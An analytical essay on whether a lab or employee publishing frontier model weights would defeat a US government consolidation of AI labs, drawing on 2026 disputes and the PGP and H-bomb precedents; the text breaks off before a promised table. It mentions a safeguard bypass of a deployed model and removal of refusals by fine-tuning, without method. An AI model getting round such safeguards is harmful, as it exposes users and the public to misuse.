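# Whether Publishing Frontier Model Weights Would Defeat the Consolidation of AI Labs

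## What consolidation would take over and what publishing weights gives away

Consolidation of AI labs means bringing the leading private AI developers under one supervised entity, by merger, state ownership or binding control. Publishing a model's weights means releasing the learned numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or one employee with the right access, might expect the US government to take over and put the leading model's weights on the internet first. The takeover might then be pointless, because the asset worth taking would already be public. Or the government might lose its monopoly on that one model but still control the chips, the researchers and the next training run. Few writers have addressed this exact question, so much of any answer is inference from work on nationalization, security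 and open models.

### Making and running a frontier model

A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its time. Its developers start with a network of hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers, set at random. They feed it text, have it predict each next word fragment, measure the error, and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce it. They repeat this over trillions of fragments, for weeks or months, on many thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model can continue a text plausibly but is a poor assistant, so the developers train it further on worked examples, people's ratings of its answers, and tasks with checkable solutions, such as programming problems. Part of this later training teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. The weights are the values of the network's numbers when training ends.

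Running a finished model, called inference, takes far less hardware than training it, but still a good deal. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte and can be copied cheaply onto an ordinary portable drive. To answer quickly, though, it has to sit in the fast memory of roughly eight to a dozen data-centre chips, which are expensive.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers that it owns or rents and sells access over the internet. Every request goes through those servers, so the developer can monitor use, block requests and cut customers off. Much of what makes such a product safe can therefore lie outside the weights. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the two models at the centre of the June 2026 dispute, share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company put Fable, the public version,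 behind classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch each exchange and block what looks like hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners. Anyone who downloaded the shared weights would not get the classifiers, and could weaken the model's trained refusals by fine-tuning, which is further training at a small fraction of the original cost.

Besides the weights, a lab has its training code and data, and the compute to train models, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. Its staff know which changes to the code and data are worth trying, and much of that knowledge is never written down. Its revenue and investors' money pay for the next round of training. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) says that frontier models are expensive to train and lose their value within months,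 when a newer one appears. If this is right, the weights lose value faster than the lab's other assets, which it uses to build the next model.

A lab that publishes a model's weights also keeps its own copy, and a government that takes over the lab still gets that copy. But the lab loses exclusivity. Anyone with servers can sell access to the model, nobody can monitor how all the copies behave, and the developer cannot turn them off. A leak or theft has much the same physical effect. People who download an open-weight model can run it, fine-tune it, and train other models on its outputs (distillation). They usually don't get its training data or training code, so they cannot repeat the training that produced it.

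### The forms consolidation could take

The most literal form of consolidation is a merger of the western labs into one project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines such a merger, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. A merger would probably reduce racing among western labs, though perhaps not by much, since regulation could also temper a race between separate labs. Pooling their chips could speed up American development, but bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might cancel the gain, and China might centralize in response. One project would have fewer security systems to breach and more state help in defending them, but it would also be a more valuable target. Forethought is very unsure about the overall effect. Its best guess is that merging would do more harm than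 good, because a single project tied closely to the government, with no western competitor, would concentrate too much power. Publishing a model's weights would wipe out the gain in security for that model but leave the pooled chips unaffected.

Schneier and Sanders propose state ownership, but only if OpenAI and Anthropic first fail in the financial markets. They would split each company in two. Congress would oversee the research side much as it oversees the national laboratories, and local or regional public bodies would run the computing side like a water or power utility. They also want the resulting models to be open and transparent. A government that followed their plan would have little reason to object if somebody published the weights first, so a state that took over the labs would not necessarily want to keep the weights secret.

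Soft nationalization is state control without ownership, exercised through contracts, licences, security rules and board seats. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats nationalization as a continuum of authority over custody, access and release, with seizure at the far end. It describes an escalation in which governments first demand visibility, through reporting, model evaluations and disclosure of large computing clusters. They then move to conditional permission, with a say over risky deployments and restrictions on the release of weights. The next stage is operational integration, with classified development, secure facilities and government-directed use of computing capacity. Hard nationalization becomes a serious option only if these measures fall short, or in a crisis. On this account, soft nationalization is already under way in the United States,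 while formal nationalization is not close.

If that sequence is right, limits on publishing weights would come midway through the process, well before anyone seizes a company. A lab that plans a last-minute release and waits for unmistakable signs of a takeover may by then no longer be legally allowed to publish.

### The Defense Production Act

The legal power raised most often in the American debate is the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 Korean War statute that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes the act's powers by how firm their legal basis is. The firmest lets the government require a company to fill defence orders before other orders for the same product. The act also lets the president compel a company to accept contracts, and allocate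 materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. The allocation power is worded very broadly, but presidents have barely used it since the Korean War, and its limits are largely untested. President Biden used a separate part of the act, which covers information gathering, to make AI developers report on training runs, safety tests and model weights, under an order that has since been rescinded.

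It is less clear whether the government can demand something a company does not make. Under the implementing regulation, a company may reject an order for an item it does not supply unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein applies this rule to two possible demands on Anthropic. If the Pentagon wanted the existing model without the contract's limits on use, it could argue that only the terms of sale had changed, and the breadth of the allocation power somewhat favors that argument. A model retrained without its safety training would look much more like a new product, and demanding one would raise free-speech questions that no court has settled. An order for a copy of the weights falls between these two cases, because the file already exists but a lab that sells only access has never supplied it to a customer.

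None of this gives the government the power to take ownership. Title II of the original act did, but Congress let it lapse in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. A government that wanted to own a lab would have to buy it or find the authority elsewhere.

Even the surviving powers expire unless Congress renews them. Most were due to end on September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, which describes a bill to extend them for five years. In October, CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026) reported that the administration planned to raise fuel output with DPA funding. But the power to fund industry is separate from the power to compel it, so the plan does not show that the compulsion powers lasted past September 30.

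### The February ultimatum

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic's contract ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that fire without human involvement. On February 24 Hegseth met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until that Friday to drop these limits. If he refused, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*, the Pentagon would either cut ties with Anthropic and declare it a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to adapt its model. The "supply chain risk" designation would require the Pentagon's other contractors to certify that they did not use Claude in their workflows. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was indispensable.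 At the time, Claude was the only AI model used in the military's most sensitive work.

Anthropic refused on February 26, and Hegseth carried out the supply-chain threat. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports, based on the later court opinion, a formal determination on March 3 and a March 6 order to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The courts have split, partly because the Pentagon relied on two different rules. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, which lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic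 a supply chain risk*). Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on October 13, and in late November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably grant one. Relations had meanwhile improved elsewhere in the administration. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Axios at the start of September, "We trust Anthropic" (Axios 2026, *Lutnick*).

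The Pentagon could already use the model and was fighting over the conditions of that use. No asset changed hands. Publishing the weights would have been a poor defence against that demand, because it would have given the military a copy that its engineers could run and fine-tune without the vendor. The military would then not have needed to force the vendor to retrain the model, which was the most legally doubtful of the demands it could have made.

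### The June order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards that got it to identify software vulnerabilities, and the government learned of this. Accounts of what happened on Friday, June 12 differ in part. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites an Anthropic source who said that officials telephoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without details. An administration official said that the government had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the newest model. The 90-minute deadline, which only the Anthropic side reported, passed with the models still running.

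The binding order came later, at 5:21 p.m. according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It was an export control that barred access by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not require a general shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. By about 10 p.m. users had lost Fable, which Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

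The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. On June 26 the government restored access to Mythos for a set of American organisations, comprising more than 100 companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic maintained that the bypass had exposed nothing special, since every model it tested, including several weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. It still trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised designated agencies expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, significant compute for government testing, and staff teams for shared government priorities.

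That is a small-scale form of soft nationalization, involving some access, some compute and some staff time but no change of ownership. Anthropic was not the only lab affected. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

The episode showed that a government can revoke access to a closed model worldwide within hours by giving an order to one company. Such an order has no effect on copies that people have already downloaded, whether or not it is legal to have them.

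### Purposes, and three meanings of "defeat"

Whether publication would frustrate a consolidator depends on what the consolidator wants. The main candidates are:

- a military lead, by keeping the strongest models for the country's own forces and away from rivals;
- control of pace and safety, by ending the race between labs and deciding when to slow down;
- prevention of misuse, by keeping dangerous capabilities from criminals and terrorists;
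- public revenue, by taking a share of the profits for taxpayers;
- limits on private power, by putting the largest decisions under public authority.

Publishing the weights would most directly weaken misuse prevention. It would also reduce revenue from that model, since others could sell it too. Control over the pace of development depends mostly on who may carry out the next large training run, and a public copy of the last model would not change that unless it was good enough to help outsiders build its successor.

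"Defeat" can mean three things here, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. First, publication, or a credible threat of it, might deter consolidation if officials concluded that a takeover was no longer worth the legal and political difficulties. This depends on what officials believe and when they believe it. Second, publication might deny the state exclusive possession, because everyone else would still have the weights after the government took the lab. For the published model, this requires only enough copies in enough places. The third and most ambitious claim is that publication would prevent lasting control of the frontier, so that the state could not decide who has the strongest models in later years. Outsiders would have to keep up, which would require chips, skilled people and a gap between open and closed models that stays small.

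If Anthropic had posted the weights shared by Fable and Mythos on June 9, the Commerce Department could still have closed Anthropic's own service three days later. But the copies would have kept running without the classifiers, available to everyone, including foreign nationals. Anthropic would have lost exclusive possession of the weights, while the department would have kept every means it had of reaching Anthropic's data centres, its foreign employees and whatever model it trained next.

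## The argument that publication makes consolidation pointless

A government gains most from seizing a lab when the lab has something nobody else has. If the weights are already on servers in dozens of countries, officials could download them without taking over the lab. This is the argument for publication as a defence against consolidation. Its steps come from people writing about espionage, openness and arms races, none of whom draws the conclusion about seizure.

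### The value of being the only owner

Much national-security writing assumes that advanced AI is worth most to a state whose rivals lack it. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will be decisive in military competition, and he warns that labs are nowhere near ready for Chinese espionage. He is not very worried about theft of the weights of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, but he wants to secure the weights of artificial general intelligence (AGI). If he is right, exclusive possession becomes valuable only above some level of capability, and publishing a model below that level would do the state little harm.

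Exclusive possession of weights is also hard to keep. *The classified frontier* (2026), an essay from the newsletter Exponential View, argues that the capability to train frontier models is "in principle, seizable" because training costs billions of dollars and only a handful of labs, nearly all of them American, can do it. It contrasts this with the spread of finished weights, which are just files. In May 2025 an OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed guards, carried the weights of o3, then the company's leading reasoning model, into Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases, for use on a classified supercomputer with no outside connection. So the US government has already obtained a leading model without taking over the company that made it. A takeover would also let the government keep the model from others and control everything else the lab owns.

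Publication makes consolidation pointless only if the other benefits of a takeover don't outweigh its drawbacks. Let E be the value to the government of holding the leading model while others lack it. Let A be the value of everything else a takeover brings, including the next training run, and let C be the drawbacks, which include expense, lawsuits, political opposition and researchers who quit. Before publication, a takeover is worthwhile if E + A is greater than C. Publication cuts E to roughly zero, so afterwards a takeover is worthwhile only if A alone is greater than C. If E is 70, A is 20 and C is 50, a takeover is worthwhile before publication but not after. If A is 60 instead, it is worthwhile both before and after.

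For some purposes E is close to zero from the start, as it would be for the public agencies that Schneier and Sanders propose.

Rivals can also reduce E without the weights. *The classified frontier* reports that Anthropic caught three Chinese labs generating over 16 million conversations with Claude to use as training data. This kind of distillation gives a competitor part of a model's ability through ordinary paid access. It supports the claim that a monopoly on one model is worth less than it looks, but it also means that publication takes less away from the state, because rivals could already get part of the model's ability.

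The best-known academic treatment of openness and monopoly is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). Bostrom argues that if every developer can use the same algorithms, or even the same source code, they will differ less in ability, and no single one is likely to become powerful enough to monopolize the benefits of advanced AI. He quotes Elon Musk, who gave as a reason for founding OpenAI that no small group can have an AI "superpower" if everyone has AI. Bostrom is discussing the prompt and continuous publication of code, algorithms and research insights, which is much broader than releasing weights. He also notes that computing power counts for more when everyone has the same software, and governments can partly control computing power, which should worry anyone hoping to use openness to frustrate a government. Openness could therefore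 strengthen or weaken the existing powers, and in 2017 he thought it unclear which.

### A prize that spreads is less worth racing for

Peter Jordan makes a related argument about the security of weights in *Hot Take*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum that compares two extremes. If anyone could easily steal any trained model, training one would bring no profit or military advantage, and only philanthropists would pay for it. If nobody could steal a model, the first company or country to reach AGI could dominate everyone else, and all of them would have a strong incentive to race. Better security moves the world towards the second extreme.

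Jordan is writing about theft, but publication would undermine the advantage of winning an AI race more thoroughly, because it gives everyone the weights at once. A government that merged the labs to win the race would be pursuing an advantage it expected to lose.

Jordan noticed that investors do not act as if this argument were true. State hackers could almost certainly steal the leading models, yet investors had just put $40 billion into OpenAI. Jordan offers no firm explanation. A likely one is that a developer earns money before anyone steals or matches its model, and that investors are paying for a series of models. A lead of a few months can be enough to justify the investment. It might be enough for a defence ministry too, in which case the eventual spread of the models would not deter the ministry.

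The economist Li Gan models the idea formally in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Three labs each decide how much of their compute to spend on making models more capable. Going faster improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize but raises the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out every lab's stake. In the baseline, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe on the way. A common rule chosen for the labs' joint benefit would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 percent.

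Most of the difference between the racing pace and the coordinated pace comes from the prize for getting ahead. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, which totals 1.39 over the 18-month race. At the racing pace, one more month of delay would reduce the hazard by 0.083. Without a prize, a lab would keep slowing down until another month reduced it by only 0.0075, even if the lab ignored the danger to its rivals. Gan then supposes that every lab publishes its capability findings at once. No lab can get ahead, so the prize no longer rewards speed. Each lab's research also advances its rivals' models, so each lab faces all the danger its own work adds. The labs therefore slow to the coordinated pace without being ordered to.

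If the world worked like that, a government would have no reason to consolidate the labs to slow them down. But Gan fitted the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the pace he had assumed, and he describes the numbers as illustrative. He also says real releases fall short of the ideal because they come late, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals read them too. A last-minute release of weights falls much further short because it happens only once, contains no research findings, and lets every lab keep its next advance to itself, which leaves the prize for that advance intact.

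Bostrom expected openness to have the opposite effect on the race. He argued that sharing algorithms brings competitors closer together, so a leader that pauses for safety work loses its lead to a less careful developer. Gan's labs have no lead to lose, but Bostrom's developers can still pull ahead because they differ in computing power and data. If a lab published one model under threat, the result would be closer to Bostrom's scenario. Some officials would see a tighter race as a reason to consolidate.

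### What defenders of open weights say about power

Defenders of open weights have written a good deal about concentrated power, but mostly about the power of companies. On July 24, 2026, more than a hundred companies signed the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to join, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. The signatories warn that dependence on a few closed models creates "single points of failure" and leaves critical technology in the hands of a few providers. They argue that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, and let customers adapt a model and run it anywhere without being tied to one supplier. They add that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'.

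They also concede that once a developer releases weights it loses control of them, and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. Somebody trying to thwart a takeover would want this. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that many ordinary supporters of open models also count it as a strength that no single company can decide who uses them or how. But the letter is about policy in normal times. The signatories ask for wider access to compute, investment in shared datasets and tools, and no premature restrictions on open models. They do not discuss nationalization, and several of them sell closed models. Nvidia has its own reasons for wanting many AI developers. Artzi's *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* points out that the company benefits when training is spread among companies too small to design their own chips.

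In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, also objects that a handful of companies decide who may work at the frontier and which research is permissible. His example is an Anthropic policy, since reversed, that could silently degrade Claude's answers to users who seemed to be training a competing system. He proposes a research commons with public and philanthropic money, top researchers and frontier-scale compute, and explicitly rejects "openness at all costs". He evidently does not think finished models would be enough to disperse power, since he asks for compute as well. He admits that even a well-funded commons could not match the largest labs' budgets.

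Ben Brooks uses the phrase "digital feudalism" in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), where he argues that if open models always trail closed ones, businesses and public agencies will have to rent their most important tools from a few firms. He would permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it posed an unacceptable risk that no less drastic measure could reduce. He accepts that developers may be unable to withdraw an open model if they discover its dangers after release. If necessary, he would require outside evaluation before release and have developers share the findings with government institutes. A company racing to publish before officials arrived would have to skip that evaluation, so Brooks's argument supports such a company less than his conclusion might suggest.

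A few writers do mention the state. On July 28, according to Axios, Mark Zuckerberg argued that putting "personal superintelligence" in most people's hands would help stop a few firms and states from controlling the future. A year earlier, though, Meta had suggested it might keep its own superintelligence models behind paywalls, as Brooks noted. In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, written in June just after the order against Anthropic, Nathan Lambert and Kevin Xu listed the possibility of the government taking shares in frontier labs among the signs of a new mood in Washington. They were arguing against a ban on open models and did not propose publication as an answer to state ownership.

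The comparison with the right to bear arms is aimed most directly at government. Open Source Defense's gun-rights newsletter *OSD 384* responds to the June shutdown of Fable by arguing that the Second Amendment suits AI better than the First. The First Amendment protects speech, while the newsletter reads the Second as holding that dangerous technology should be decentralized and that its good uses will take care of the bad ones. It calls for rights to create, sell, buy and possess AI, but recommends that Anthropic and OpenAI file a lawsuit. A reader goes further in a comment, arguing that companies with huge losses and a constant need for capital and physical resources are easy to pressure, whereas people can run open-weight models locally. In the reader's account, supporters of encryption won the "crypto wars" of the 1990s mainly because nobody could stop them, and the legal arguments mattered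 less.

### PGP, 1991

Encryption scrambles a message so that only the intended recipient can read it. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a freelance programmer in Colorado, had half-written a program that would let ordinary people encrypt their email. Then Senator Joe Biden put a passage into Senate Bill 266, an anti-crime bill, saying that communications systems should let the government obtain the plain text of messages. According to Brookings' *How Joe Biden Accidentally Helped Us All E-Mail in Private*, Zimmermann worked day and night for months, dropped his plans for a business and missed five mortgage payments in a row because, he said, he had to "change the facts on the ground" before Congress acted. On June 5 he sent the program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), to a couple of friends, and the next day it was on the internet for anyone to take.

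Zimmermann (1995), in *Author's preface to the book*, writes that he gave PGP away to preempt any later attempt by the government to suppress the technology, which is the motive at issue in the AI case. The passage in the bill, which was non-binding, failed soon afterwards. Zimmermann credits a public outcry led by civil liberties groups, and the publication of PGP did not cause the defeat.

PGP's release succeeded over a longer period. According to *Cypher Wars* in Wired, Jim Bidzos, whose company held patents that PGP used, pressed CompuServe, America Online and several universities to remove the program, but could not stop it from spreading. US export rules classed strong encryption software as a munition, and in 1993 customs agents began investigating Zimmermann for letting PGP spread abroad. The publicity made PGP more popular. Prosecutors dropped the case in early 1996, and according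 to Zimmermann (2021), in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, the export restrictions collapsed in 2000, nine years after the release.

Those nine years would have gone differently if nobody had been able to improve the program. A good code-breaker could have defeated the first version. But Zimmermann had published the source code, the human-readable instructions from which a program is built, and volunteers in several countries improved it. By September 1992 they had released version 2.0 in ten foreign languages, with much stronger encryption and a new way for users to vouch for one another's keys. In his November 1994 preface, Zimmermann writes that very little of his original code remained. Robert Morris Sr., a retired National Security Agency official, later told him that in 1991 the agency had particularly worried that the source code would teach people to write such software themselves.

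Published weights do not teach people to build models in this way, since they usually come without the training data and code. James Landay, quoted in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough*, sees a "wide gap" between open-weight and open-source AI for this reason. Many volunteers fine-tune open-weight models, but replacing a frontier model takes another training run, whereas PGP's volunteers could replace nearly the whole program on ordinary computers. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that people who download a model "can use it but not improve upon it". That is too strong for fine-tuning, but it holds for the large advances that separate one generation from the next. Alexander recalls that he assumed otherwise in 2016, when he objected to OpenAI's plan to be open because he thought AI would consist of algorithms that could leak and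 make anyone a frontier lab.

The government's aim in the PGP case was also different. Officials wanted to be able to read everyone's messages, not to have PGP for themselves, and each person who used PGP directly defeated that aim. A government that consolidates AI labs to obtain the strongest model still has that model after publication, and copies elsewhere hurt it only to the extent that it wanted to keep the model from others. PGP is therefore a better precedent against a government trying to keep AI out of private hands than against one trying to build the best AI.

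### The hydrogen bomb article, 1979

The case of *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, shows what happens when officials learn of a publication in time. In February 1979 the freelance writer Howard Morland drafted an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He said he had assembled it from unclassified sources. The Carter administration sued under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which treats the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone conceives it.

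A federal judge first issued a temporary order against publication, and in late March Robert Warren granted an injunction in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). He knew of no earlier order of its kind against a publication in American history. Warren feared that the article could help a medium-sized country avoid unproductive approaches and get a hydrogen bomb sooner. He did not think it was a do-it-yourself guide. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", he wrote, since that takes a large, sophisticated industry and resourceful scientists. He reasoned that a later court could correct the error if he wrongly stopped the magazine, but that nobody could undo a nuclear war.

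The injunction held for almost six months, until other people published. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory had written to Senator John Glenn, pointing out public sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, then described the secret in a letter to another senator, which a small Madison newspaper, the *Press Connection*, ran in full on September 16. The Justice Department dropped its case the next day, as The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* reported, and gave the newspaper's publication as the reason, according to *Wrestling with Leviathan*, from *The Progressive*'s archive. The department left open the possibility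 of prosecutions. *The Progressive* had spent $150,000 on lawyers by then, and printed Morland's article that November.

In this case publication ended exclusivity, much as the argument predicts. An injunction can protect a secret only while it is secret, so the government had nothing left to win in court once one newspaper had printed the letter. The magazine was held up for half a year because it had announced its plans, but the newspaper printed the letter without notice and ended the matter in a day. An AI lab that tells officials before it publishes may likewise lose the chance, though a release by somebody else would have the same effect.

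But the government gave up only the lawsuit. It kept its arsenal, and everyone else still faced the same obstacles, because an article supplies no uranium, plutonium or factories. Morland (1999) writes in *The Holocaust Bomb* that he and his editors had agreed from the start that any limit on nuclear weapons would have to rest on control of nuclear materials, since the information would get out. He observes that more than two decades after publication, the same five countries as in 1979 were still the only acknowledged owners of hydrogen bombs. Morland uses this as evidence that the article did no harm, a conclusion in which he has an obvious interest. It also shows how little an article could do to break those countries' monopoly.

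Published weights would do more than Morland's article, because they are a finished product. Anyone who can rent a suitable server can run them the same day, so they resemble PGP in that respect. For someone who wants to build the next frontier model, they are more like Morland's article, which might save a competent state some time but did not supply the materials or the industrial plant. A government that had lost control of one model's weights could then apply Morland's advice about nuclear materials to chips.

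## The argument that publication gives up only one generation

A government that controls the lab making the next model may not mind for long that it has lost exclusive possession of the current one. On this view, power at the frontier comes from the ability to keep producing better models. The public keeps its copies of the published model, but the lab can still make better ones. Few if any writers have used this argument against publishing before a takeover. Its parts come from work on the economics of AI models, the nationalization of labs and the distribution of power.

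### What a lab keeps when it loses a model

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) measured how fast a single model loses value. It used weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch from one company's model to another's by changing one string of text. The median frontier model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, and after a year it kept about 4 percent. Its weights had not changed, but better models released by rivals took about four fifths of the lost share.

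The study also estimates that the capability a developer carries over into its next models loses roughly 40 to 50 percent of its value a year, compared with 96 percent for a single model. So a lab that publishes its weights gives away an asset that would have lost most of its market position within a year anyway. It keeps the longer-lasting capability, which would pass to whoever controls the lab next.

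These figures are shares of a market that grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier model's first year. The median frontier model still on sale after a year was earning about as much as before. OpenRouter's customers also switch unusually easily, and large companies that have built a model into their systems probably move more slowly.

OpenAI's finances support this too. GPT-5 was the company's flagship for only four months, from August to December 2025. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that OpenAI made about $2 billion in gross profit in that time, after spending about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch. The comparison is rough, since nobody can cleanly assign research costs to one model. The paper adds that the research probably also went into later models, and that even a loss-making model helps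 a company raise money for the next. If so, a lab's owners are paying mostly for future models, and a government that took over the lab would be too.

### A seized copy and a published copy age together

*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier lab, applies this idea to the state in an invented scenario that extends the February dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The government first uses its purchasing powers to get an existing model on its own terms. jhallard calls this victory "a depreciating asset". Within a quarter, other closed models have overtaken the government's model, and within a year it may be worse than what capable hobbyists run on their own machines. The government therefore demands the latest model, then a say in how the lab trains it, and finally control of the company. The first concession damages the company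 but leaves it intact. After the government forces it to retrain a model, senior researchers begin to leave, and investors and customers follow, until the government controls a lab that is no longer at the frontier.

jhallard explains a lab's lead by several feedback loops. People use the best model, and their use produces data for training the next one. Revenue makes it easier to raise money, which buys chips. A better coding model helps the lab's own staff build its successor sooner. Somebody who downloads the weights can use the coding model too, but does not get the lab's customers, investors or chips. jhallard concludes that the frontier is "a living process, not an asset".

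The essay's argument also applies to publication, though the essay does not discuss publication as a defence. If a seized model is of little strategic use to the government after a year, a published model is of little strategic use to everyone else after the same time. An employee who tells officials that the weights are not worth taking because they will soon be out of date cannot also expect publishing those weights to preserve the balance of power for years.

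The later part of the scenario is more favorable to the publisher. A model goes out of date only because somebody builds better ones, so if a takeover slows a lab as badly as jhallard expects, the published copy of its last model stays close to the lab's best for longer. In the scenario, other labs are free to overtake the damaged one, but a merger of every western lab would remove most of them. The published model's main competitors would then be the merged lab and foreign developers.

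### Using a model and improving it

The argument relies on Scott Alexander's point in Astral Codex Ten that people who download a model cannot improve on it the way a lab can. If they could, publication would give away both the model and the ability to make models, and a government could not regain its lead by taking over one company.

In practice, better models have needed more resources. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by an AI safety researcher, compares AI with the computing of the 1960s and 1970s. Hobbyists who disliked the big machines of companies like IBM built small, cheap ones, and their movement led to the Apple II and the personal computer. AI systems, by contrast, are becoming larger and more expensive, so the few organisations that can afford them may capture all the economic value. The essay holds that people and legislators can still choose a more decentralized future.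 But cheap hardware spread computing power in the 1970s, and publishing a large model's weights does not make its successor cheaper to train.

Dario Amodei takes a similar view of foreign states in a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than America's. He says whether those models have open weights is "irrelevant" to this fear, since the most dangerous one might be trained in secret and given only to the army and the security services. He would restrict chips instead. Amodei runs a company that sells closed models, though he says he is not trying to protect it from competition. His reasoning would also apply to a consolidated American lab, which could train a much stronger model in secret even if the public had copies of last year's.

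The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, doubts more generally that open models would disperse power. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) notes that Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate operating systems although open alternatives exist. The comparison is a little unfair to open software, since Linux, an open operating system, runs most of the world's servers. But Linux, like PGP, depended on people being able to rewrite its source code, so its success does little to answer Aguirre's doubt about weights. He puts more hope in public and nonprofit AI development and in widespread ownership.

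*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) takes the opposite view, that open weights spread the capacity to "develop, govern, and benefit from AI" beyond a few incumbents by lowering barriers to entry. This depends largely on what counts as development. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outside developers can adapt open models to minority languages, legal drafting or medical notes, while a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. A small company could therefore adapt an open model without any prospect of developing a leading one.

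*Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum for people who run models themselves, reports that these users benefit from being able to work offline, keep sensitive data on their own machines and avoid silent updates that change how a model behaves. The study describes open models less as a means of democratization than as "tools for autonomy under constraint". A government that took over the developer could not easily take this autonomy away, but users would still depend on someone else for a better model.

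### A toy example

This example uses invented numbers and measures capability in months of frontier progress, with the published model at zero on the day of its release. A merged lab advances one month per calendar month, while outsiders who start with the published weights advance 0.3 months. After t months the gap is t − 0.3t = 0.7t, which is 8.4 months of progress after one year and 16.8 after two.

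How far outsiders fall behind depends on the difference between the two speeds. If outsiders managed 0.9, they would be only 1.2 months behind after a year. If they stayed at 0.3 but the merged lab slowed to 0.5, they would be 2.4 months behind. The merged lab could realistically slow down because of the bureaucracy and lost innovation that Forethought warns of. But unless outsiders match the lab's speed, the lab will eventually regain any lead it wants.

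The example so far leaves out developers who would have released open models anyway. In July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 approached the performance of the American frontier, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Suppose such developers trail the frontier by L months and keep up with its pace. They are then at t − L, and reach the published model's level when t = L. From then on, everybody would have had an equally good open model even if the lab had not published its own, so publication gives outsiders that level of capability about L months early.

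The table sets L at six months, which is roughly the gap Alexander assumes.

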